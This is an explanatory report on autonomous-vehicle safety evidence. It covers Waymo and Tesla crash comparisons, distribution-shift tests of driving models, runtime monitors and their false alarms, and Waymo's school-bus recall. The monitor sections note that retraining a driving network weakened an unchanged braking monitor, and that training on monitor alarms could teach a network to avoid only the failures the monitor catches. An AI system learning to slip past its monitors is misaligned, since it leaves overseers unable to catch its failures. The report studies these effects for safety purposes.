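| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
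| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure means very little, because one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate there 48% below the human rate. (IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the figure as 4%.) By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

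In San Francisco, the two studies differ more in their crash rates for human drivers than in their rates for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate, while Waymo reports 90%. But Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo put it at 6.71, more than five times as high. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo was driving mainly in the city itself. Waymo's approach is better for testing whether a robotaxi is safer than the drivers around it, but it depends on a model of local crash risk that Waymo helped to develop. The cruder method used by Teoh and colleagues also shows a large reduction in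 injury crashes, which is reassuring.

The 68% also depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged too minor to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and the researchers excluded 308 of them. Counting all 372 would have given a rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate, though that comparison would have been unfair because people don't report every scrape.

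Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate if its total were 203 instead of 64. For that to be true, the researchers must have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, or 45%. Their own check makes this unlikely. Federal reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers coded as reportable, but in only 16% of those they coded as not reportable. If 16% of the 308 did belong in the count, Waymo's total would be 113, and its rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate.

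The study's analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage data from Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies involved.

### Which crashes remain

Teoh and colleagues found the sharpest contrast in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice in 50 million miles, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, though with so few crashes there might be no real difference. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes studied, and the researchers thought it was or might have been the main contributor in only 10.

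The study found a rate of crashes with cyclists 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later figures cover more than five times the distance and show 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company that reports to NHTSA. The study used a language model to sort written crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. It covered 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which 456 to 576 were driverless, depending on how "driverless" is defined.

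Two differences held under every definition that Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road, was between a fifth and just over half as large. A share can fall because other crashes increase, so these results don't show whether driverless cars crash less. They fit Waymo's figures, in which intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

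The result for turning is the weaker of the two because it relies on the language model's labels, which Jang could not check for this type of crash. The crash reports' data fields don't record enough to identify a turn across another vehicle's path. For most crash types, Jang could compare the labels with these fields, and they matched 74% of the time.

For rear-end crashes, Jang used quasi-induced exposure. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of strikers to struck among human drivers is 1. If being struck is mostly bad luck, the number of times a fleet's cars are struck indicates their exposure to traffic, and the number of times they strike another car indicates how they drive. In the more severe crashes, driverless cars struck another car about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.12.

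When a driverless car is struck, its own driving may be part of the cause. A car that brakes sharply for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and each such collision makes its ratio look better. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when they were struck. This is only partly reassuring, because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

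In an older study that Jang summarises, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched crashes of automated and human-driven cars by circumstances. Automated cars did better in most conditions, but their odds of a crash were about five times those of human-driven cars at dawn or dusk and twice as high when turning. The sample included both driverless cars and cars with driver-assistance systems, so the result may not apply to a fleet like Waymo's. It is still a reason to break Waymo's record down by light conditions, which the company's published comparison doesn't do.

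Jang also describes three traps in the federal data, each of which could mislead an overseer who took the files at face value.

Companies record driverless crashes differently. When nobody is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in 2023, entered a remote operator. Selecting the crashes marked "None" therefore produces 455 Waymo crashes and one other, so the result describes Waymo almost entirely, rather than driverless cars in general.

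Towing is also a poor guide to severity. The files contain 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The automated cars were usually the ones standing still, so they can't have been seriously damaged five times as often. Companies send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home.

Injury comparisons also favor driverless cars because they were empty in about half of their crashes, which left fewer people to hurt. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about two fifths of the gap. Having fewer people at risk does reduce injuries per mile, but it isn't evidence of better driving, and the benefit would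 shrink if robotaxis added many empty trips to the roads.

The written descriptions are also a source of error. In 26 crashes, the data fields showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the company's account, even when instructed to go by the point of contact. Many accounts omit facts that appear elsewhere in the same report. Of 512 crashes in which a data field named a police agency, the model labelled 237 as not worth reporting because the description never mentioned police. Teoh and colleagues read the same kind of text, so their count of 64 may be somewhat low too, though probably not by enough to overturn the result.

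### Insurance claims

Before hundreds of millions of miles of data were available, the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to measure how often other people claimed against the car's liability insurance. Claims avoid the problem of deciding what belongs in a police report, and they put more weight on crashes for which the car might be to blame. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the results of the larger study, from 2024. Over 25.3 million miles, there were nine claims for property damage and two for injury, which were 88% and 92% fewer, respectively, than for human drivers in the same areas.

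The study also addressed a common objection to crash comparisons, that Waymo's cars are new and have safety features, such as automatic braking, that would help any driver. When the researchers compared Waymo only with recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explained very little. However, Waymo had only two injury claims in the study, and it has now driven more than ten times as far with newer software. The study is most useful today as a sign that a third kind of record is consistent with the other two.

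### Tesla's claim

Tesla executives have said that Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, is up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla reached this figure by counting only crashes with a deployed airbag for its own system, but all crashes, including minor ones, for human drivers.

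Counting different kinds of crashes for two drivers can distort a comparison of their safety. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 1.61 airbag crashes and 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, with the injury figure including an allowance for unreported crashes. Comparing one driver's airbag crashes with another's injury crashes would therefore make the first look more than twice as safe, even if both were average. Also counting the second driver's crashes in which nobody was hurt would widen the gap further.

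Reuters also objected that Tesla compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. A similar correction made little difference in the Swiss Re study, but the remaining gap was very large and the study counted the same kind of insurance claim for both groups. Nobody can tell how much of Tesla's tenfold advantage would remain unless the data match in both vehicle age and the kind of event counted.

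Even a perfect comparison of Tesla's system with human drivers would measure something different from Waymo's, because Tesla's record improves whenever the person at the wheel prevents a crash. A low crash rate could mean that the software is excellent, that drivers catch many of its mistakes, or that they switch it on where crashes are less likely.

Carscoops reports that a Tesla policy manager told Swedish officials the company's system could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those figures are for a scenario in which Teslas using the system replace every vehicle in the United States. The Swedish Transport Agency replied that it would "look behind headline figures". By then, the Dutch regulator had approved the system and was seeking clearance for the whole European Union. In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA whether it had ever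 evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data. The published figures are not enough to determine how safe Tesla's system is, though none of this shows that it is unsafe.

### What the crash record leaves out

Both Waymo and IIHS leave freeways out of their comparisons. IIHS had to because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways before 2025, and Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. Freeway driving is simpler in some ways, with no intersections and few pedestrians, but a mistake at 65 mph is much more likely to be fatal. The five cities in Waymo's comparison also get little snow. The figures are good evidence about city streets in mild weather, but applying them to other roads or weather is guesswork.

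Deaths are the other large gap in the comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for any Level 4 vehicle from July 2021 to the end of 2024, but this is weak evidence of Waymo's safety. Human drivers in their data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the death rate in the previous section, partly because one fatal crash can involve several vehicles.) At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about a third of the time.

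Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse. That category contains only about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, unless others are missing because Waymo hasn't yet obtained the police report.

A separate count of fatal crashes would be useful. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, and a fleet no safer than they are would have one or none less than 2% of the time. The right benchmark for Waymo's slower streets is probably lower, so having no fatal crashes would be weaker evidence of safety. On the stricter measure of deaths per mile, the fleet is just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires even with no deaths.

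Waymo has also tried to answer the question by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but simulating crashes that people caused can't reveal fatal crashes that only a machine would cause.

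The evidence also comes almost entirely from Waymo. American developers must report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders could not calculate Cruise's crash rate and cannot calculate Zoox's. Companies with poor records have little reason to volunteer their mileage. Waymo's results therefore show what a driverless fleet can achieve, but they are a poor guide to how the next company's fleet will perform. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that present data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Changes to federal reporting in 2025 removed many trivial incidents from the files but still didn't require companies to report mileage.

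Crash counts also miss bad driving that injures no one. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin illegally passed a stopped school bus but didn't hit a child, so the incident isn't counted in the company's injury rate. Such an event becomes known only if someone reports it or looks for it.

These figures cannot show that a good driving model no longer needs human oversight, because a low crash rate could result either from effective oversight or from software that hardly needs it. Throughout those 271.3 million miles, remote staff were available to help when the software could not determine how to proceed, and engineers reviewed the driving and released corrections. Waymo describes remote assistance as part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. If its staff find and correct a fault after ten incidents, the crash record includes those ten but not the hundreds that might have followed.

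Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even with no one in the car ready to brake. This record weighs against one kind of oversight, a supervising driver in every car, because that driver would have little left to prevent on city streets.

To separate the software's contribution from that of Waymo's staff, an outsider would need crash rates for each release and a log of the faults that staff found and corrected between releases. Waymo doesn't publish these data. Jang points out that the Waymo of mid-2023 and the Waymo of mid-2024 are in effect different drivers, but Waymo combines all its releases because dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics.

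## Tests of models and automatic monitors in unfamiliar conditions

Crash records describe only the places and weather in which a fleet has already driven. To find out how a learned model performs elsewhere, researchers train it under one set of conditions and test it under another, using recorded drives or a simulator. Most models do worse under the new conditions, sometimes by a few per cent and sometimes so badly that they can't finish a short trip. Researchers have also built monitors designed to detect when a model is likely to fail. These catch a useful share of problems, but they raise many false alarms, and a monitor that works well with one version of a model may work less well with the next.

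### Moving models to new roads

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons. It used about 45,000 recorded scenes from a public Waymo dataset to train and test four motion-forecasting models, which predict where a vehicle will be a few seconds later. The models' errors on a random sample of scenes held out of training were almost the same as on familiar scenes. The researchers then retrained the models, this time holding out the roughly 15% of scenes that stood out most in one respect. As a control, they included a small, naive model that received only the car's own past movement, with no map or other traffic.

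| Scenes kept back for testing | Change in final position error, four models | Change for the naive model | Change in predicted collisions, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual road layouts | 8% to 37% higher | 5% lower | 0% to 9% lower |
| Risky interactions | 8% to 21% higher | 3% higher | 21% to 45% higher |
| Busy scenes with irrelevant road users deleted | 21% to 27% higher | 12% higher | from 39% lower to 12% higher |

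Final position error is the distance between where the vehicle ended up and the nearest of the model's six guesses. A predicted collision is a forecast path that passes within 25 cm of where another road user actually went.

The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight roads with few junctions, which seem easier than the city streets in the training data. The naive model did slightly better on them, so the scenes probably weren't harder. The four full models did worse because the roads were unfamiliar. In the busy scenes, deleting people and cars that didn't affect the vehicle shouldn't have changed the forecast. But the naive model's error also rose in these scenes, so perhaps half of the loss in accuracy comes from the choice of scenes.

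The risky scenes produced a fairly small rise in position error but the largest rise in predicted collisions. A developer who tracked only position error would have missed most of the problem. Wayformer, the model with the lowest position error, predicted collisions more often in these scenes than the naive model did. AutoBot lost more accuracy than any other model but had the fewest predicted collisions, so a large percentage loss in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is less safe.

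Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston and had it drive nine-second simulated trips in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The policy reached its destination in 42% of the trips, left the road in 36%, and hit another vehicle in about 4%. When they trained a policy in Singapore and moved it to Boston, it still kept left, and in one example two cars collided head-on after 3.6 seconds.

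A policy that learned from the same number of Singapore scenes succeeded in only 55% of the Singapore trips, so changing cities lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, to 42%. The remaining failures came from training a policy by imitation on just 3,200 scenes.

Other results suggest that the loss depends heavily on what else changes along with the city. In *RoCA* (2025), a planner called SparseDrive, trained in Boston, had an average position error of 0.54 metres in Singapore, and 0.11% of its planned paths led to a collision. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a version of SparseDrive was run without retraining on recorded drives from Germany, where its error was 4.22 metres and its collision rate 2.73%. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the Boston and Singapore recordings come from one dataset, made with the same type of car and cameras, which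 may be why moving between those cities appears to do so little harm.

A better planner reduced the German collision rate to 0.68%. A far larger model trained on much broader data had a smaller position error than this planner but more collisions. It also took almost two seconds per frame on an ordinary graphics card, which is too slow for driving.

Results also vary between test sites. *CORAL* (2026) describes a policy that learned to drive in one simulated town and then drove in seven others. It finished 94% of trips in one unfamiliar town and 68% in another, with no other traffic in either. A developer who tested it only in the first would have greatly overestimated how well it drives in the second.

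### Construction zones

Road work can also suddenly make a familiar city unfamiliar. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of work zones in 17 US cities into simulations and tested five planners in them. Three were purely learned, one followed hand-written rules, and one combined a learned planner with a rule-based safety check. The planners received the exact positions of all road users and objects, so any failures were due to planning rather than perception.

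| Planner | Type | Score out of 100 | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| Pluto, without rules | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto, with rules | Combined | 57.5 | 4.7% |

The human drivers in the videos scored above 90, though under a more lenient definition of where a car may drive. The researchers selected the scenes partly because of those high scores. PlanTF's low collision rate is unimpressive because it made little progress along the road.

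The main difficulty was the temporary road layout. Removing the moving vehicles from the simulations made little difference to the scores. Cones often lead drivers out of the lane shown on the map, and planners that follow the centre of the mapped lane don't follow the cones. The rule-based planner had this problem too. Commercial systems have also had trouble in real construction zones.

### Ways to recover the lost performance

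The most direct remedy is more training on the new conditions. When Ghosh and colleagues gave an end-to-end planner additional training on work-zone scenes, its sideways error fell by 65%, and adding scenes from more cities helped further. This works only after someone has noticed that the training data lack a condition and has collected examples of it.

Wang and colleagues adapted a driving policy from Boston to Singapore without any recorded driving from Singapore. They built a simulator from the city's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, then trained copies of the Boston policy together in it for a billion steps. Each car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged departures from the policy's original human-like driving. Success rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of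 training they picked. The same training on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore, so using the local map mattered more than the extra training.

The reward should be checked the way Knox and colleagues checked older ones. If a successful trip earns 1 point and a crash loses 0.75, a trip with probability *p* of success breaks even when *p* = 0.75(1 − *p*), which gives *p* of about 0.43. On points alone, the car would accept up to a 57% chance of crashing, and only the link to human driving prevents this. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the reward crude to show that the method didn't depend on fine tuning, and they don't consider the result ready for the road.

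A car could also adjust its own model as it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests this under severe disturbances such as dense fog and sensor noise. The method changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters and takes 20 milliseconds. It adjusts the perception layers to make their outputs more decisive, and keeps the change only if the adjusted model would have predicted the car's latest position better than the unadjusted one. On average this recovered 36% of the lost position accuracy and 30% of the rise in collisions on one benchmark, but only 9% of the lost driving score on another.

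On the first benchmark, the car's "latest position" came from a recorded drive, so the model's predictions were in effect compared with the movements of a competent driver. A car that drives itself would compare its predictions with its own movements, and if it had been driving badly in the fog, agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the predictions were good. It would also be running software that no engineer had reviewed in exactly that form.

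### Calibration and confident mistakes

How dangerous a wrong prediction is depends on the confidence attached to it. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen: of all the pedestrians to whom it gives a 10% chance of stepping into the road, about 10% should do so. In symbols,

P(event | stated probability = *p*) = *p*, for every *p*.

Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gave every pedestrian the average chance of stepping out would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help predict which ones would step out.

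A change in conditions can make a model poorly calibrated even if it still ranks risks correctly. In 2020 Americans drove about 11% fewer miles than the year before, yet NHTSA counted about 7% more deaths. A crash-risk model that scaled the 2019 deaths by traffic would have forecast an 11% fall, and actual deaths would have been about 20% above its forecast. The model might still have identified the most dangerous junctions correctly. A highway engineer choosing which junction to rebuild would then have lost little, but an insurer setting premiums also needs accurate levels of risk.

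For a car, the dangerous error is a probability that is far too low. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times worse than slowing down unnecessarily. The car should then slow whenever the chance of the pedestrian stepping out exceeds about 0.1%. If the true chance is 20%, a model that estimates 5% is badly wrong, but the car still slows. With an estimate of 0.01%, the car does not slow, and because the estimate is so close to zero, it gives a monitor no sign of uncertainty to detect.

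*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists overconfidence among the main reasons why a neural network's own scores can't be used directly to detect its failures. In an aviation example from *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), a small network had to keep a simulated aircraft on a runway's centre line. In many runs, the aircraft settled on an imaginary line parallel to the real one, more than five metres away, and kept taxiing along it.

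Navarro and colleagues' tests of forecasting models give some indication of how informative the models' confidence scores are. One of their error measures adds a penalty of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the best of its six predicted paths. AutoBot's penalty was 0.694, or (5/6)², in every test. It must have given all six paths the same probability, so its confidence scores carried no information in familiar or unfamiliar scenes. The penalty for another model, MTR, rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in the altered busy scenes, which means that the model gave more probability to the wrong paths.

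### How runtime monitors look for trouble

A runtime monitor can check a model's inputs, its internal workings, its outputs, or the car's situation as a whole, but whichever it checks, it will miss some problems.

The simplest monitors use the model's own uncertainty. If a detector gives an object a probability *q* of being a pedestrian, the prediction's entropy is −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). This is highest, at 0.69, when *q* is 0.5, and is about 0.06 when *q* is 0.99. High entropy can trigger an alarm. But the entropy at 0.99 is the same whether the object is a pedestrian or a poster of one, so this monitor misses confident mistakes. Checking whether several separately trained networks disagree helps, unless their training data all had the same gap.

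Novelty detection checks whether a scene resembles the training data. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) describes a monitor that splits the last few seconds of a vehicle's movement into two halves and uses a small network, added to the forecaster, to predict the second half from the first. Because the second half has already happened, the monitor can calculate the error at once. It then calculates how much the error would change the network's final layer if the network were trained on the scene. A large change suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

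The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On recorded drives in cities and weather absent from the training data, the method reached 71%, against 57% for the best earlier method. The plain prediction error reached only 51%, so a scene can be new without being harder to predict.

On another dataset, where the new element was a type of manoeuvre, the method scored between 70% and 79%. But the unfamiliar scenes often produced a weaker push than the familiar ones, and the monitor relies on the opposite. De Vita and colleagues suspect that the forecaster hadn't trained properly after they removed so many examples. An alarm level set on one dataset could therefore flag familiar scenes and miss unfamiliar ones on another.

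Other monitors compare whole collections of data. The SafeML approach measures the statistical distance between the training data and what the car's sensors have recorded since. One measure it uses, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of training images but 70% of this week's images fall below a certain brightness, the distance between the two brightness distributions is at least 0.4.

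In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tried several of these distances on street images of 23 kinds of object. Their network identified 91% of objects correctly on average but only 76% of barriers, and the barrier images were also unusually far from their training images. The result is encouraging, but the test images were a random half of the dataset's own validation images, so conditions had not been deliberately changed. The study shows that difficult types of object tend to lie further from the training data, but not that the method would notice a new city. Bergler and colleagues had also not yet chosen a distance at which to raise the alarm, and their program was too slow for a moving car. Estimating a distribution takes many images, so the method seems better suited to a developer checking a fleet each week than to a single car approaching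 a hazard.

Rule checks test a model's decision without examining how the model reached it. An emergency-braking rule, for example, compares the distance to an obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop. In the work-zone tests, the version of Pluto with a rule-based check had a collision rate of 4.7%, compared with 10.5% for the version without one. Rules also have weaknesses. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, a simple laser sensor can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, so a rule that stops for both will stop far too often. Where cones lead traffic across a double yellow line, a rule against crossing it would block the only correct path.

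The remaining approach is to forecast violations of a safety limit. A developer runs thousands of simulations and records the conditions, the model's outputs and a safety measure, such as distance from the centre line. The developer then trains a second model on these records to forecast a range of possible values for that measure over the next few seconds. If the least safe end of the range crosses the limit, the monitor raises an alarm. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, tested several forecasters on the taxiing aircraft and a simulated lane-keeping car, and found that the Temporal Fusion Transformer was best at predicting imminent violations and required an acceptable amount of computation.

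An advantage of this method is that it checks for danger instead of novelty. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar input is often harmless and familiar input is sometimes dangerous. Sharifi gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal in the road for a pedestrian and stops, a perception error that requires no alarm. However, the forecaster learns from simulated failures, so it may do poorly on failures that the simulations never produced.

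### Rare hazards and false alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of hazardous scenes and gives a false alarm in only 1% of safe ones. Suppose also that 1 scene in 10,000 is hazardous. In a million scenes there are then 100 hazards, and the monitor catches 95. There are also 999,900 safe scenes, which produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%.

If a car encounters a new scene every ten seconds and its monitor raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100 safe scenes, a false alarm occurs about every 17 minutes, while a real hazard occurs about once in 28 hours of driving. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about 1 in 10,500 safe scenes without missing more hazards.

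Few published tests reproduce these odds. De Vita and colleagues also used their monitor to predict crashes in a simple driving simulator, where half of the 2,000 test runs ended in a crash. One second before impact, the monitor scored 96% at junctions and roundabouts and over 99% at merges. In the aircraft study, 52% of the runs included a violation of the centre-line limit.

A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. If the scores of dangerous and safe scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 96% that catches 95% of the dangerous scenes raises false alarms in about 20% of the safe ones. With an AUROC of 71%, it raises them in about 80%. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the 1% false-alarm rate assumed in the example is evidently optimistic.

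The car also needs time to respond to a warning. De Vita and colleagues' monitor calculates its score in only 3 or 4 milliseconds, which leaves nearly all of that last second. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres in a second and needs about 13 metres to stop under firm braking on a dry road, so an automatic system that braked at once could just avoid a stationary obstacle. From 50 mph, it would still hit the obstacle at about 30 mph. A person who had to hear the alarm, look up and find the brake would use most of the second before braking.

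Whether false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. Emergency braking every 17 minutes would be intolerable and would cause crashes, whereas slowing slightly would do little harm. The same monitor could do much better as a filter for the developer's reviewers, because in the example the 1% of footage it flagged would contain 95% of the hazards. About one in every 106 flagged scenes would contain a real hazard, compared with one in 10,000 without the filter, which makes the override inequality much easier to satisfy.

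### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

Terrosi and colleagues, whose result was cited earlier as a warning about overseers, examined whether a monitor needs to be retested each time the driving model changes. If tests show that a monitor prevents 75% of the crashes a model would have, and that share stays the same for later versions, the developer could multiply each new version's crash rate by 0.25 instead of testing the monitor again.

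A single end-to-end network, trained by reinforcement learning, drove the simulated car. The braking monitor was ordinary software with no learned parts. It compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on an object, while the driving network relied on other sensors. This design follows good engineering practice because a separate sensor and a simple program are less likely to share the network's faults.

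Each of the five saved versions of the network attempted trips from 150 starting points in four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The simulator then replayed the same drive with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without the replay, an early false alarm would have slowed the car and changed the rest of the drive, so nobody could have said whether the monitor had prevented that particular crash.

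The crash rate with the monitor on equals the rate without it multiplied by the share of crashes the monitor fails to prevent. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| **Lightest traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km, monitor off | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km, monitor on | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
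| Crashes per km, monitor off | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km, monitor on | 0.173 | 0.204 |

With the monitor on, the fifth version crashed more often than the second at all four levels of traffic, though in the lightest traffic the difference is too small to mean much. Averaged over the four levels, the shortcut would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth version, 39% below the measured rate of 0.174.

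Training helped overall, since the fifth version was much safer than the first even with the monitor on. But the third version was worse than the second. The study followed only one network through training, so it can't show how common such reversals are.

The experiment also favored the monitor, because false alarms couldn't cause a crash. The monitor raised them in between 0.4% and 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, although they probably came in bursts. A manufacturer would have to make such a monitor far less sensitive before putting it in a car, and it would then prevent fewer crashes than the table shows.

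Each time a developer retrains the driving model, it has to test the model and the monitor together, even if the monitor hasn't changed, which is expensive. Terrosi and colleagues also suggest that using the monitor's alarms as a training signal could make matters worse, because the network would learn to avoid the situations that the monitor catches but would still get into those it misses.

### What the laboratory leaves out

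Many of these experiments run on recorded data, where a model's mistakes don't affect what it sees next. If a planner drifts half a metre to the left, the next frame still shows the view from the original driver's position. On a real road the error carries over, the scene becomes a little less familiar, and the next decision may be worse. Simulators such as Wang and colleagues' account for this. But theirs, like the one used for the work zones, supplied the positions of other vehicles directly, so it couldn't be used to test how a planner responds when fog hides a car.

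The models also differ from those on the road. University groups mostly test networks that they can download or afford to train, and Navarro and colleagues had to use a version of MTR less than half its original size. A company with millions of miles of recordings may see a much smaller drop in performance when it moves to a new city. It can also keep its cars out of the snow or stop the service while engineers investigate a problem, and no benchmark accounts for either precaution.

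In most tests the researcher also chooses what will change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, try to avoid this with a simulator in which other road users usually behave normally but occasionally do something dangerous, in any combination. They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one run a car cut in, and Autoware braked to a stop. The other car drove off, Autoware pulled away very slowly, and the car behind hit it. A test that covered only the cut-in would have recorded a success, because the crash depended on two events in a row and on Autoware's slow restart between them.

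In about 6,000 simulated runs, Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, which Sun and colleagues put at some 2,000 times the human rate. The two rates may not be directly comparable, because the human rate looks like one for crashes reported to the police, whereas a simulator can count every contact. The result also depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones. Autoware had perfect information about its surroundings, which would tend to make its crash rate too low.

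Even this simulator draws its dangerous events from types that its designers defined in advance, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or a lane closed by cones. These events can combine in ways nobody planned, but the simulator can't produce a type of event that nobody defined.

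## What incidents and recalls show about unintended behaviour

Driverless cars on public roads encounter events that no one designed into a simulator, and when a car handles one badly, the investigation often shows why. According to Waymo's recent recall filings, some of its cars detected a hazard and drove on anyway, and similar incidents continued after some repairs.

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA and fix it, a process called a recall. Recalled driverless cars rarely have to go to a workshop. Waymo owns its cars and can send them new software, so it has sometimes finished the repair before filing the report.

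### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and away along the other side. Video reached the news media, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), lists only that incident. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the investigators thought it very likely there had been others.

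Waymo explained why its cars had passed stopped school buses in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that stop the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had not caused this problem before a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car past the extended stop arm.

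It seems reasonable for a car to make room for a bus that is trying to pull out, and for engineers to improve predictions. The fault lay in how the software ranked two rules, and it did no visible harm until somebody changed a different part of the system. Terrosi and colleagues found something similar in simulation, where retraining the driving network made an unchanged monitor less effective. A test of whether the car could recognise a school bus would have missed the fault, because these cars were already stopping for the bus.

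On the day of the Atlanta incident, Waymo's own monitoring picked up a case in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. The company only later identified this as the first known case of the fault. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The fix reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last for an incident on 14 November. None of the cars had hit anyone.

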